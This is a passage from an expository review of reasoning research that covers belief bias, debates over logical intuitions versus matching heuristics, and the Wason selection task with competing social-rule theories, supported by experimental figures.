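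Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to 16 data sets that other psychologists had cited as evidence for separate intuitive and reflective processes. For three of the data sets, the original papers reported how much people's answers varied, and none of those three showed a significant reversal. For the other 13, the researchers had to assume a standard deviation. Six showed a significant reversal with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and none did with 20 or 30.

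One of the 13 came from a study of belief bias, Evans, Handley and Harper's *Necessity, possibility and belief*, which asked people what was necessary and what was possible. The conclusions were believable, abstract or unbelievable, and each was necessary, impossible, invalid but tempting, or invalid and unconvincing. These twelve conditions kept the same order under both questions, apart from differences that chance could explain, whichever standard deviation the researchers assumed.

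### Replies to the one-scale account

A test that finds no reversal may have had too little data to detect one, particularly if people's answers vary widely. Rips did find a reversal. A single scale can still explain it if people use their background knowledge when asked what is plausible and set it aside when asked what is valid. But then the question changes what they consider as well as where they put the cutoff, which is a large part of what defenders of two kinds of reasoning believe.

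Singmann and Klauer (2016) propose a dual-source model, in which people combine their knowledge of the subject with information from the argument's form, which does not depend on the subject. People could still merge the two sources into a single scale. But if they give more weight to form when asked about validity, their ranking of the arguments can change, which a change of cutoff alone cannot cause.

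The dispute over the number of processes also doesn't settle whether people understand necessity. In the invented example, a perfect reasoner would accept both valid arguments under either question, judge neither invalid argument necessary, and call only the plausible invalid one likely. These answers fit a single scale too, with the valid arguments at the top. But Rips's reversal includes a mistake, because a valid argument should never rank below an invalid one, even when the question is about likelihood.

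Adults respond to the word "necessarily" mostly in the right way, becoming stricter about invalid arguments but hardly any stricter about valid ones. A higher cutoff for accepting arguments could explain most of this change. In the 2018 experiment by Stephens and colleagues, validity accounted for 41 per cent of the variation within people's answers to modus ponens (MP) and affirming the consequent (AC) arguments, while the difference in its effect between the two questions accounted for only 2 per cent. People asked about necessity still accepted more than a fifth of Heit and Rotello's invalid arguments, even when the arguments were only about letters.

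## Are quick, intuitive answers guided by logic or by surface cues?

Many psychologists have argued that belief bias occurs because people know almost at once whether they believe a conclusion but need time and effort to work out whether it follows, so belief often decides the answer. This explanation comes from dual-process theories. These theories distinguish Type 1 processes, which run automatically, take little mental capacity and are usually fast, from Type 2 processes, which need working memory and tend to be slow (Thompson et al., 2018).

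In the older version of the theory, Type 1 processes supply a first answer, which Type 2 processes may or may not correct. For example, in one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost a dollar and ten cents, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, and people have to check it to find that the right answer is five cents. Psychologists who applied the theory to arguments tended to attribute quick answers to belief and slow ones to logic. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the theory's main advocates, have since objected to this, because either type of process can produce right and wrong answers.

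Early evidence for quick, automatic answers came from studies of surface cues as well as belief. Peter Wason and Evans gave people a conditional rule and asked which cards they would have to turn over to test it. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* recounts that most people chose the cards the rule mentioned. Wason and Evans called this "matching bias" and attributed it to automatic processes outside awareness.

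Several experiments have found that a conclusion's validity interferes with people's judgements of whether it is believable. This contradicts a prediction of the view that people judge believability quickly and reason logically more slowly. On that view, believability should interfere with judgements of validity but not the reverse, because someone asked only whether a conclusion is believable could answer before doing any logical work.

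### Judging belief, liking and brightness

Simon Handley, Stephen Newstead and Dries Trippas devised the basic method, in which people see simple arguments and judge sometimes whether the conclusion is valid and sometimes whether it is believable. *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016) extended it to harder arguments. In one problem, the premises were that if a child is happy, then it cries, and that a child is happy. The conclusion that the child cries is valid but not believable. Forty-five students judged modus ponens (MP) and modus tollens (MT) arguments of this kind, and 84 others judged syllogisms. The table gives the share of answers that were correct for the question asked.

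| | Believability, logic agrees | Believability, logic conflicts | Validity, belief agrees | Validity, belief conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 93% | 63% | 97% | 73% |
| MT | 91% | 67% | 86% | 69% |
| Simple syllogisms | 87% | 73% | 90% | 72% |
| Complex syllogisms | 85% | 76% | 71% | 50% |

With modus ponens, conflict between logic and belief lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points when people judged believability and by 24 when they judged validity, so logic interfered with belief more than belief interfered with logic. With complex syllogisms the drops were 9 and 21 points, so belief interfered more. Trippas and colleagues concluded that people start working on logic and belief at the same time, and that whichever is easier finishes first and interferes with the other. The first experiment favoured logic in one respect, because every problem ended with "does it follow", even when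 the answer buttons read "believable" and "unbelievable". But the syllogisms had no such question, and validity still affected judgements of their believability.

In 2012, Kinga Morsanyi and Handley showed people the premises of an argument and then its conclusion, and asked them only how much they liked the conclusion, on a five-point scale. People gave higher ratings to the conclusions of valid syllogisms. The researchers reasoned that a valid conclusion fits the picture people have already formed from the premises, so it is easier to take in, and that this ease feels pleasant. With Trippas and another colleague, they later reported that people also rated valid conclusions as physically brighter.

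The finding that people like valid conclusions more had a flaw. Morsanyi and Handley used each conclusion only in a valid argument or only in an invalid one. "Some ice creams are not hot", for example, always came after "no ice creams are vons" and "some vons are hot", which do not imply it. People may therefore have liked the statements in the valid arguments more for reasons unrelated to logic. In *Intuitive Logic Revisited* (2014), Singmann, Klauer and Kellen repeated the original study with 22 English speakers and found the same preference for valid conclusions. They then gave 57 people versions in which chance decided whether each conclusion came with premises that implied it. "Some ice creams are not hot" could now come after "no hot things are vons" and "some vons are ice creams", which do imply it. The preference disappeared. When they combined three such experiments, with 287 participants,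 the data favoured the best statistical model without an effect of validity over the best model with one by about 31 to 1.

The brightness effect also shrank when researchers accounted for differences in how well people perceive brightness. In other experiments, people with less working memory available had more trouble telling valid from invalid arguments, even when they were only rating how much they liked the arguments. Purely automatic processing should not depend on working memory, so some of what looked like intuition in the liking studies was probably deliberate thought.

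### Doubt and time pressure

Another method is to look for signs of doubt in people who give the wrong answer. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, used problems about probability instead of deduction. In a typical one, a psychologist has descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and draws one at random. It describes Jo, who is finishing an engineering degree and likes loud music and beer. People usually answer that Jo is a man, though the numbers make a woman far more likely. The control version swaps the group sizes, so that they and the description suggest the same answer. Psychologists call each group's share of the total its base rate, and they call the two versions conflict and no-conflict problems.

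The 247 students solved 20 per cent of the conflict problems and 95 per cent of the others, and rated their confidence after each one. Their confidence was about 10 per cent lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers counted only wrong answers. It also appeared when they compared only each student's first problem, so practice does not explain it. A second experiment found a similar drop when people judged a man more likely to be an accountant who played in a rock band than to play in a rock band. Confidence on such problems dropped by 10 per cent among sixteen-year-olds and by 4 per cent among thirteen-year-olds.

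In earlier work, people who thought aloud while solving the problem about Jo hardly ever mentioned the group sizes unless they gave the correct answer. De Neys and colleagues inferred that people sense something is wrong with their answer without being able to name the principle they have broken. They acknowledge that the drop in confidence also fits a weaker interpretation, in which people consider both answers but find the correct one less persuasive.

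According to *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who gave the tempting wrong answers still rated their confidence above the midpoint of the scale. In some studies they were as confident as people who had solved versions of the problems without a trap. A dip in confidence therefore indicates slight unease rather than awareness of a mistake.

The most direct way to study intuitive answers is to leave people little time to think. In the two-response method, people answer a problem quickly and then answer it again with no time limit. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical version, in which people briefly see four dots in a nine-square grid and must remember the pattern while they solve the problem. They have three seconds to give their first answer, about as long as they need to read the problem and click. The memory task takes up working memory, leaving little for deliberation.

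Some people answer correctly even when they answer quickly and intuitively, and people answering this way accept valid arguments more often than invalid ones. When people rethink their answers, they change them less than the older theory predicts. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that the vast majority of people who were right after rethinking had been right the first time.

There is no established limit on how long an answer can take and still count as intuitive, as *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* acknowledges. The study shortened its deadline from 6 seconds to 5.5 and made the pattern harder to remember, to reduce the chance that people were deliberating.

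### De Neys's logical intuitions

To explain such findings, Wim De Neys, a psychologist at the French research agency CNRS, proposed in 2012 that people have logical intuitions, so a problem can bring a logical answer to mind as automatically as it brings a belief. When the two answers differ, people feel the conflict, which slows them down and lowers their confidence. They often give the answer based on belief anyway, because it is stronger and they fail to set it aside. On this view, bias comes mostly from this failure rather than from having no grasp of logic.

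De Neys and his co-authors argue in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues, 2018) that, apart from trained logicians, people have logical intuitions only for simple problems that they have met often enough to get a feel for their structure. Modus ponens (MP) is the obvious candidate, since people hear and use such arguments every day.

### Matching

Researchers who studied believability usually compared MP with a version that has the opposite conclusion. These two differ in matching, the sort of cue that Wason and Evans had studied, as well as in validity. Affirming the consequent (AC) separates matching from validity. Here are both forms with their altered versions, all starting from "if Anna is at work, her phone is off":

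| | Second premise | Conclusion | Matches? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | Anna is at work (p) | Her phone is off (q) | Yes | Yes |
| Altered MP | Anna is at work (p) | Her phone is on (not q) | No | No |
| AC | Her phone is off (q) | Anna is at work (p) | Yes | No |
| Altered AC | Her phone is off (q) | Anna is not at work (not p) | No | No |

Someone who judges by validity will prefer MP to altered MP, but has no reason to prefer AC to altered AC, because neither conclusion follows. Someone who uses the matching heuristic, accepting a conclusion because its parts match those of the premises, will prefer both MP and AC to their altered versions.

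In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues found that people rated the conclusions of affirming the consequent (AC) arguments as more believable than those of altered AC arguments, just as they did with modus ponens (MP). In *Illusory intuitive inferences* (2023), Ghasemi, Handley and Stephanie Howarth report that people made the same kind of errors when the experiment contained no valid arguments, as long as matching suggested an answer that clashed with belief. Handley, who had helped to run the experiments that first suggested an intuitive sense of logic, was now a leading critic of that interpretation.

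### Teaching people that AC is invalid

If people's sense of validity influences what they find believable, teaching them that AC is invalid should weaken its influence on their judgments of believability. If they are only matching, the lesson should make no difference. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens tested this in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025) with 202 students at two Australian universities. Each student judged 64 arguments, half before and half after a lesson in logic. The arguments included MP, MT, AC, denying the antecedent (DA) and an altered version of each. A red cue told the student each time whether to judge validity or believability.

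The lesson used diagrams to explain why MP and MT are valid and why AC and DA are not. The table gives the gap in acceptance between the ordinary and the altered versions. A gap of 0.81 means acceptance was 81 percentage points higher for the ordinary version.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Judging validity: MP and MT | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Judging validity: AC and DA | 0.81 | 0.50 |
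| Judging believability: MP and MT | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Judging believability: AC and DA | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Before the lesson, the students did not distinguish the valid forms (MP and MT) from the invalid forms that match (AC and DA), whether they were judging validity or believability. Afterwards they accepted AC and DA as valid much less often. Their judgements of believability changed by only 0.09, which was within the range of chance.

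The lesson had not worked well, however. In a test at the end of it, the students correctly judged about 90 per cent of MP arguments and 72 per cent of MT arguments, but only 54 per cent of AC and 52 per cent of DA arguments, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Students who had hardly learned that AC is invalid could not be expected to use that knowledge in their other judgements, whatever the source of their intuitions.

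Ghasemi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 130 students and a better lesson. They dropped MT and DA, taught the altered versions as well, and had students who scored below 90 per cent on the test start again, up to twice. The average score rose to 90 per cent, and leaving out the 32 students who never reached the target made little difference to the results. For judgements of validity, the gap between AC and altered AC fell from 0.93 to 0.21, while the gap for MP stayed close to 1. For judgements of believability, the gap for AC grew by an estimated 0.12, though this could be chance.

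So the students had learned that AC is invalid and could use this knowledge when asked about validity, but they still rated its conclusions as more believable than those of the altered version. The order of the arguments differed between the two questions by more than chance would explain. A single scale of argument strength had fitted most of the data on what is necessary and what is likely, but it did not fit these judgements.

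A defender of logical intuitions can object that a single lesson gives people knowledge, whereas intuition takes years of practice. Ghasemi and colleagues reply that they meant to remind people of what they already know about "if", and that short training has improved people's quick answers on other kinds of problem. This reply is only partly convincing, because the students clearly did not already know that AC is invalid. The results from before the lesson are better evidence for matching, since they do not depend on how people learn.

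### Seven seconds

Kosourikhina and Handley gave 94 students seven seconds to judge each of 20 arguments containing invented words, with premises such as "if a reptile is a yesp, then it is a saig". The students accepted 73 per cent of the valid arguments and 66 per cent of the invalid ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment with about 150 students, the figures were 63 and 62 per cent. With little time and nothing to believe or disbelieve, the students hardly distinguished the valid forms (MP and MT) from the invalid ones (AC and DA).

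The same students also judged ordinary arguments without a time limit and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If people intuitively know that AC and DA are invalid, they should be less sure of themselves when the conclusion is believable, because belief then conflicts with logic. The first experiment found the opposite:

| Average confidence | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
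|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments (MP, MT) | 76 | 69 |
| Invalid arguments (AC, DA) | 66 | 72 |

The reversal makes sense if AC and DA seem valid to people, because they would then feel uneasy about the arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that humans are flowers. When Kosourikhina and Handley treated the invalid arguments as valid, the usual drop in confidence reappeared. Students who accepted more of the invalid arguments in the seven-second task also accepted more of them in the ordinary task.

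Brisson and colleagues had already found the same reversal in response times. Across their two studies, people took an average of 8.2 seconds to give a wrong answer to an MP argument when belief and logic conflicted, and 6.0 seconds to give a right answer when belief and logic agreed. For AC, the times were 5.6 and 7.0 seconds. De Neys, one of the researchers, thus had evidence that any intuitions people may have about invalid arguments do not follow logic.

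The seven-second task is a limited test of matching because all 20 arguments had matching conclusions, so a student inclined to say "yes" to everything would have produced similar figures. The published percentages also combine MP with MT, which most people find harder, and could hide a quick and reliable grasp of MP alone. Kosourikhina and Handley say they cannot be certain that the task isolates intuitions.

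### What else could produce the pattern?

AC may seem right for reasons other than matching. People may hear "if" as "if and only if", which would make the intuition logical. Ghasemi and colleagues reply that people accept MP more readily than AC, which they would not do if they always heard "if" this way. People may also accept AC because they picture too few cases, as the theory of mental models holds. Kosourikhina and Handley doubt this explanation because people should then find MT harder than MP, but participants' confidence showed the same signs of conflict on both.

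Probability is a more serious alternative explanation, because it makes the believability ratings look sensible. In the invented record of Anna's 100 afternoons, she was at work on 50 of them. Her phone was off on 60 afternoons, and she was at work on 45 of those. Learning that her phone is off therefore raises the probability that she is at work from 50 to 75 per cent. Someone who then finds "Anna is at work" more believable than "Anna is not at work" has weighed the evidence correctly, though the conclusion does not follow logically. Ghasemi and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have been doing something like this.

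"Matching" also has to mean more than repeating words. To avoid the word "not", the researchers used opposites such as "hungry" and "full". In one of their MT arguments, the premises are that if John is hungry, then he has eaten too little, and that he has eaten too much. The conclusion is that he is full. The word "full" appears nowhere in the premises, while the altered conclusion, that John is hungry, exactly repeats a clause of the first premise. A person who went only by repeated words would choose the altered version. To match here, people have to recognise that "too much" reverses "too little" and that "full" reverses "hungry", which takes some understanding of the sentences.

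### The defenders' replies

The critics' own data offer some support for logical intuitions. In the second training experiment, the gap in believability between the ordinary and altered versions was 0.72 for MP, which is valid, and 0.55 for AC, which is not, so validity seems to have added something to the effect of matching. In *People Like Logical Truth*, Nakamura and Kawaguchi also report that both matching and logic affected how much people liked conditionals. Ratings were highest for cases that made a conditional true, lowest for cases that made it false, and in between for cases that did neither.

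Another reply is to use problems that have no conclusion to match. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 people on such problems. In one, a study included 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers, and one participant was strong. People estimated the probability that this participant belonged to a given group, and were told to base their estimate either on their beliefs about the world or on the statistics. The researchers scored each estimate from 0 to 100 by how well it fitted the instruction.

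The average score was 83 when the description and the numbers agreed and 61 when they conflicted. The difference was similar under both instructions, so the numbers affected even people who were supposed to ignore them. People also took longer to respond when the two conflicted, averaging 7.6 seconds instead of 6.1. The researchers then tried less extreme groups, such as 700 and 300, and told people which kind of judgement to make only after they had seen the whole problem. The scores of 41 people still fell from 67 to 57 when the description and the numbers conflicted. The effect also appeared with groups of about 70 and 30.

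These results show that the numbers influence judgements that are meant to rest on belief alone, and matching cannot explain them. Ghasemi and colleagues object that people need only notice which number is larger. That is far from applying the laws of probability. Suppose that the description fits boxers ten times as often as engineers. With 995 engineers and 5 boxers, the probability that the person is a boxer is 50 out of 1,045, or about 5 per cent. With 700 engineers and 300 boxers, it is 3,000 out of 3,700, or about 81 per cent. Someone who always favours the larger group is therefore right in the first case and wrong in the second. The people in these experiments also had no deadline, so their judgements may not have been purely intuitive.

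De Neys has meanwhile changed his theory so that the dispute matters less to it. In his more recent account, a problem can bring several intuitive answers to mind, none of which has to be logical, and people start to deliberate when these answers together leave them uncertain. Kosourikhina and Handley think their results fit this account well, since a clash between matching and belief can cause uncertainty as easily as a clash between logic and belief. But if the account is right, a feeling of conflict is not evidence that people intuitively know any logic.

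Quick judgements still depend on more than belief, and for simple arguments such as MP they usually agree with logic. Ghasemi and colleagues think that genuine logical intuition is "rare at best", though a few of their students did seem to give validity more weight after the lesson. Their experiments cannot settle how rare it is, because separating validity from matching requires all four combinations of the two, and the experiments include no valid arguments whose conclusions do not match.

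The argument "Anna is not both at work and on the phone; she is at work; so she is not on the phone" is valid, even though it goes from an affirmative premise to a negative conclusion, as altered modus ponens does. Braine and O'Brien included this form among the rules that people apply almost without error. If people under time pressure also accepted the argument, or if it made its conclusion more believable to them, the matching heuristic could not explain why.

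## Do social rules help people reason logically or give them another standard?

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people chose the cards a rule mentions. Their experiment used a version of the selection task, which Wason devised in 1966. People taking it have to work out what evidence would show that a conditional is false, rather than judge a finished argument. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, and most succeed when it is about who may drink beer. Psychologists disagree about whether the beer rule helps people reason logically or gives them another standard that happens to pick out the same cards.

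### Four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if the letter on a card is a vowel, the number on its other side is even. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

| Card | Part of the rule | What the hidden side could reveal | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
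| A | p | An odd number would break the rule | Yes |
| K | not p | Nothing, because the rule does not cover consonants | No |
| 4 | q | Nothing, because a consonant may have an even number | No |
| 7 | not q | A vowel would break the rule | Yes |

Only a vowel with an odd number (p without q) can break the rule, so the answer is the A and the 7. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 46 per cent of people chose the A and the 4, 33 per cent chose the A alone, and 4 per cent chose the A and the 7. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) puts the usual success rate among college students at under 10 per cent.

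People who took "if" to mean "if and only if" would have to turn over all four cards, and few do, so that reading does not make their choices correct. Most people accept modus tollens (MT) when someone shows them the conclusion, so ignorance of MT does not fully explain the error either. The selection task gives people no conclusion to accept, and they have to think of turning over the 7 themselves.

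### Rules that most people get right

In 1972 Johnson-Laird and two colleagues asked people in Britain to imagine sorting mail and enforcing a rule that a sealed envelope needs a fivepenny stamp. Some envelopes showed whether they were sealed, and others showed one of two stamps. With the envelopes, 81 per cent chose the right ones to check, but only 15 per cent of the same people solved the version with letters and numbers.

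The best-known example comes from the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox. Participants play a bouncer in a Boston bar, enforcing a law that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Four cards represent customers and show "drinking beer", "drinking Coke", "25 years old" and "16 years old". *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) reports that about 75 per cent of people correctly choose the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

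Familiarity seems to explain some of these results but not others. Anyone who has known an under-age drinker can remember a case that breaks the drinking rule, and at first the postal rule fitted this explanation too. It did not help American students, who had never had such a rule, and in Britain it helped older people, who remembered a real one, but not younger people. However, Ken Manktelow and Evans used rules such as "if I eat haddock, then I drink gin", and in four experiments the familiar food and drink made no difference. A department-store rule that a manager must sign the receipt for any purchase over $30 reliably helped people, though they can hardly have remembered seeing an unsigned receipt.

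### Permission schemas

Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people reason with sets of rules that they have learned from everyday life, each suited to one kind of situation. They called these sets pragmatic reasoning schemas. The permission schema covers situations in which someone may take an action only after meeting a precondition. Applied to the bar, it has these four rules:

| Customer | Rule in the schema | Check this customer? |
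|---|---|---|
| Drinking beer | Must be over 20 | Yes |
| Drinking Coke | Need not be over 20 | No |
| Aged 25 | May drink beer | No |
| Aged 16 | Must not drink beer | Yes |

People already know the rule about the sixteen-year-old, which gives the same result as modus tollens, so they do not need to prove it by supposing something and refuting it. Knowing the rules about the Coke drinker and the 25-year-old keeps them from making the errors that correspond to denying the antecedent (DA) and affirming the consequent (AC).

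The schema's rules still differ from those of logic. "Anyone over 20 may drink beer" does not follow from "anyone drinking beer must be over 20", because the law might also bar people with a recent drink-driving offence. Cheng and Holyoak regarded the schema's rules as useful guides that sometimes lead to conclusions that are not strictly valid.

If they were right, a reason for an odd rule should help people who have never come across it. They tested 88 students in Michigan and 82 in Hong Kong, where a postal rule like the British one had been in force until about six months earlier. One problem used the postal rule. In the other, an immigration officer had to check that any form marked "entering" also listed cholera. They gave each student a reason for one of the two rules. The reason for the postal rule was that the post office charges more for personal mail, which people nearly always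 seal. The reason for the immigration rule was that the form lists inoculations and the rule protects passengers from cholera.

When the problem gave a reason for the rule, students in both places did well on both problems. Without a reason, only the Hong Kong students did as well, and only on the postal rule, presumably because they already knew the reason for it. Cosmides puts the success rates at 85 to 90 per cent with a reason and 55 to 60 per cent without. The rate without a reason is high for this task, perhaps because students could go back and change their answers after reading the problem that included one.

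Cheng and Holyoak then tested a permission rule with no concrete content. Among 44 other students, counting only the problem each did first, 61 per cent solved a problem about checking a regulation of the form "to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P", while 19 per cent solved one about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission problem restated its rule in other words and the letters-and-numbers problem did not. But the difference is large, and nobody could have solved the permission problem by remembering a particular person who had broken such a rule.

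### Looking for cheats

Leda Cosmides, then at Stanford University, thought that the permission schema was too broad. She argued from evolution that although exchanging favours benefits both sides, the ability to do it cannot spread through a species unless individuals notice partners who take a benefit and give nothing back, because those who miss such partners give favours and get no return. She inferred that people have mental procedures specialised for exchange, which direct attention to anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not given what the exchange requires.

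Under her theory, familiarity should not matter, so she invented rules from imaginary cultures. In one story, men of the Kaluame people get a facial tattoo when they marry. Cassava root in the story is a delicious and powerful aphrodisiac, and the elders, who disapprove of sex outside marriage, allow only married men to eat it. The participant has to enforce the law that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo. In another story, the same sentence is a claim in an anthropologist's report, and the participant has to find out whether it is correct. A second pair of stories used antelope meat and ostrich eggshells.

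In an experiment with 24 Harvard students, 75 per cent chose the logically correct cards when the rule was an unfamiliar law about a rationed benefit. Only 21 per cent did so when the same rule was presented as an anthropologist's claim, and 46 per cent did so when the rule was a familiar claim about which transport people take to which part of the city.

### Turning the rule round

These results could still mean that exchange makes people more logical. To test this, Cosmides stated the same law the other way round: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The men who might be breaking the elders' law are the same, but the logically correct cards are different:

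| Card | Could he be a cheat? | "If he eats cassava, he must have a tattoo" | "If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | Yes | p: turn over | q: leave |
| No tattoo | Yes | not q: turn over | not p: leave |
| Has a tattoo | No | q: leave | p: turn over |
| Eats molo nuts | No | not p: leave | not q: turn over |

People who test the sentence as worded should change their choice when the order changes, while people looking for cheats should not. Cosmides tested the law and a private deal, in which a ruthless chief offers hungry men cassava root in return for wearing his tattoo. The men are tattooed in the evening, but the chief need not hand over the food until the next day, so he is the one who might cheat. Each experiment used a new group of 24 students.

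| | Chose the two cards that catch a cheat | Chose the two logically correct cards |
|---|---|---|
| Law, usual order | 75% | 75% (the same cards) |
| Law, switched order | 67% | 4% |
| Private deal, usual order | 71% | 71% (the same cards) |
| Private deal, switched order | 75% | 0% |

Of the 48 students who saw a switched rule, one chose the logically correct pair. The order of the rule hardly affected which single cards students chose. With the usual order, 43 of 48 students chose the person who had taken the benefit and 39 chose the person who had not paid. With the switched order, 44 and 36 of 48 did. No more than three students chose either of the other two cards. The pair that catches cheats under a switched rule is also an extremely rare answer to ordinary selection problems. Across all four experiments, only one person gave it for a rule that was not a switched exchange.

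So the students were not testing the sentence as worded, but it is less clear that they were being illogical. "If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava root" is a strange law if it obliges married men to eat an aphrodisiac, and Cosmides thinks that people read it as "he *may* eat cassava root". On that reading, a tattooed man who eats nuts is only declining a privilege, and no card could reveal an offence. But the story also says that only tattooed men may eat the root, and the students chose the cards that test this rule. They may have drawn correct conclusions from the law as they understood it. In the private deal, students were asked whether the chief had got away with cheating anyone, which also pointed to the answer. The logically correct pair of cards would have caught men who cheated the chief.

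### Benefits or reasons?

The permission schema and the cheat procedure predict the same choices for the switched law, because under either theory people check those who have taken the action and those who have not met the precondition. Cosmides therefore compared exchanges with permission rules that had a purpose but involved no benefit. In one story, students assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City because its residents pay more for a better school. In the other, both schools are equally good and the education board needs accurate figures to allocate teachers.

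| Rule | Order | Benefit at stake | Purpose but no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Usual | 75% | 30% |
| Cassava root and antelope meat | Usual | 80% | 45% |
| School | Switched | 65% | 0% |
| Cassava root and antelope meat | Switched | 80% | 10% |

The figures are the shares of students who chose the cards for people who had taken the action and people who had not met the precondition. Each comes from 20 Stanford students. They seem to show that giving a rule a purpose is not enough to get people to choose these cards, and that the rule must involve a benefit someone might steal.

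In *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that the stories differed in much besides the benefit. In the cassava story with a benefit, the participant enforced a law on men whom the elders distrusted. In the one without, the participant had to find out whether a supposed rule was true, and the text was so unclear that it had several possible readings, most of which did not make the rule a permission. They also thought that Cosmides had stretched the idea of exchange to fit the evidence, since turning 21 is not a payment to anyone and a passenger who has a cholera inoculation gives nothing to the immigration officer.

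Cheng and Holyoak then wrote rules in which nobody could cheat. In one story, islanders believe that vicious spirits roam at night and that a piece of volcanic rock tied to the ankle makes the wearer invisible to them. The rock is abundant and free, and anyone going out at night must wear it. With this rule, 86 per cent of 37 students solved the problem, and the same share did so when the rock had to be obtained from a priest at great expense. The figure was 62 per cent for an abstract rule about protection during hazardous activities and 28 per cent for the rock rule without any explanation.

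People can thus spot a breach that harms only the person who commits it, which the cheat procedure was never meant to detect. But the unexplained version is a poor comparison, because Cheng and Holyoak presented it as a custom that explorers had reported and a hypothesis to test. They had criticised Cosmides for changing the task in the same way.

Supporters of specialised procedures responded by adding another. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) describe the mind as having one system for social contracts and a second for managing hazards. This accounts for the volcanic rock case, but a theory that adds a system for each new kind of rule that people find easy is hard to refute. Performance on such problems also seems to be related to general ability. In 2011 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people 70 selection problems. Performance on the kinds of rule that should matter to an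 evolved mind was more closely related to general intelligence than performance on arbitrary rules was.

### Breaking a law and refuting a claim

If the tattoo rule is a claim about what Kaluame men do, a man without a tattoo eating cassava root makes it false. If it is a law, he has broken it, but it is still in force. Philosophers call claims about what is the case descriptive and rules about what is required or permitted deontic. The article *A cheater-detection module?* describes the usual result, which is that people fail the selection task with descriptive rules and solve it with deontic ones.

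This difference is the main objection to treating the bar problem as a test of logic. A bouncer takes the rule for granted and looks for offenders, whereas someone testing the vowel rule has to work out what would make a general statement false. The inference also changes. If all the men who eat cassava root have tattoos and this man has none, it follows by modus tollens that he is not eating it. If they are only *required* to have tattoos, it follows that he must not eat it, but he may be eating it anyway, which is why an inspector checks him. So the 75 per cent who pick out the sixteen-year-old have not shown that they know how to refute a claim.

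Cosmides can accept most of this, since she never held that her students were being logical. She can also point out that looking for offenders is not enough to make the task easy. All her problems asked for violations, but only 25 per cent of students solved the one in which a school clerk checks that students' documents carry the right number code for their letter rating. Griggs and Cox likewise found that only a quarter of people solved a rule that anyone wearing blue must be over 20, unless they had already done the beer problem. People also seem to need to see why the rule exists or why someone would want to break it.

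The objection also applies to the claim that the card selection task proves people illogical. In *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that psychologists have widely misinterpreted the task because they misunderstand logic. In their view, people first have to work out how to interpret a rule, and logic helps describe both that step and the reasoning that follows.

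### Relevance

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 1995 that the selection task hardly involves testing a rule. On their account, people understand the rule as they would anything else they are told. They draw out its consequences until they find something worth knowing, then choose the cards that bear on it. The vowel rule makes people think of cards with a vowel and an even number, so they choose the A and the 4. A drinking law is worth stating only because some under-age people would like to drink, so it makes people think of a sixteen-year-old with a beer.

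If so, people should also do well on a statement of fact, provided that the exception is what matters. Suppose a company claims that if a patient took its pill, the patient survived. Anyone who doubts this will want to know whether the patients who died had taken the pill, and "died" is the not-q card that people neglect when it is a 7. Sperber, Cara and Girotto wrote descriptive rules on this principle, and people did much better on them than on the usual letters and numbers. (A rule that people would hate to be true may have a similar effect, because they hope to find an exception.)

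This account explains why giving a reason for the postal rule helped, and why free volcanic rock worked as well as expensive rock. Fiddick and colleagues replied that relevance alone cannot explain all the effects of content, and that specialised systems for exchange and danger are still needed. Sperber and Girotto have since argued that the cheat-detection theory remains untested, because its supporters have relied almost entirely on the selection task.

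### Two hundred and twenty-eight experiments

The largest review of the task is a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird published in 2018. Their earlier conference paper, *The Wason Selection Task* (2017), reported that people tend to overlook one of the cards that could refute the rule. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarizes the main findings of the full paper. People do not choose each card independently. In 99 experiments, their choices were more regular than in 10,000 simulations of each experiment that assumed independent choices. People tended to choose cards that matched the rule, cards that could refute it, or both. Certain contents, instructions and ways of presenting the task made them more likely to choose the refuting cards.

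Ragni and colleagues explain this with mental models. People who picture only a vowel with an even number choose the matching cards, and they choose the 7 if they also picture the excluded case, a vowel with an odd number. On this view, a social rule helps people choose correctly by making the excluded case easy to think of, and is neither a source of logic nor a substitute for it.

The review concluded that its results eliminated most of the 15 rival theories, and that its own theory fitted the data better than the one serious competitor left. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), a page on the model theorists' website, reprints critics' objection that some of the tests used to eliminate theories cannot tell them apart. The critics add that the winning model often fails to fit the data, and that different settings of it can produce identical predictions, so no data could determine which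 settings are correct.

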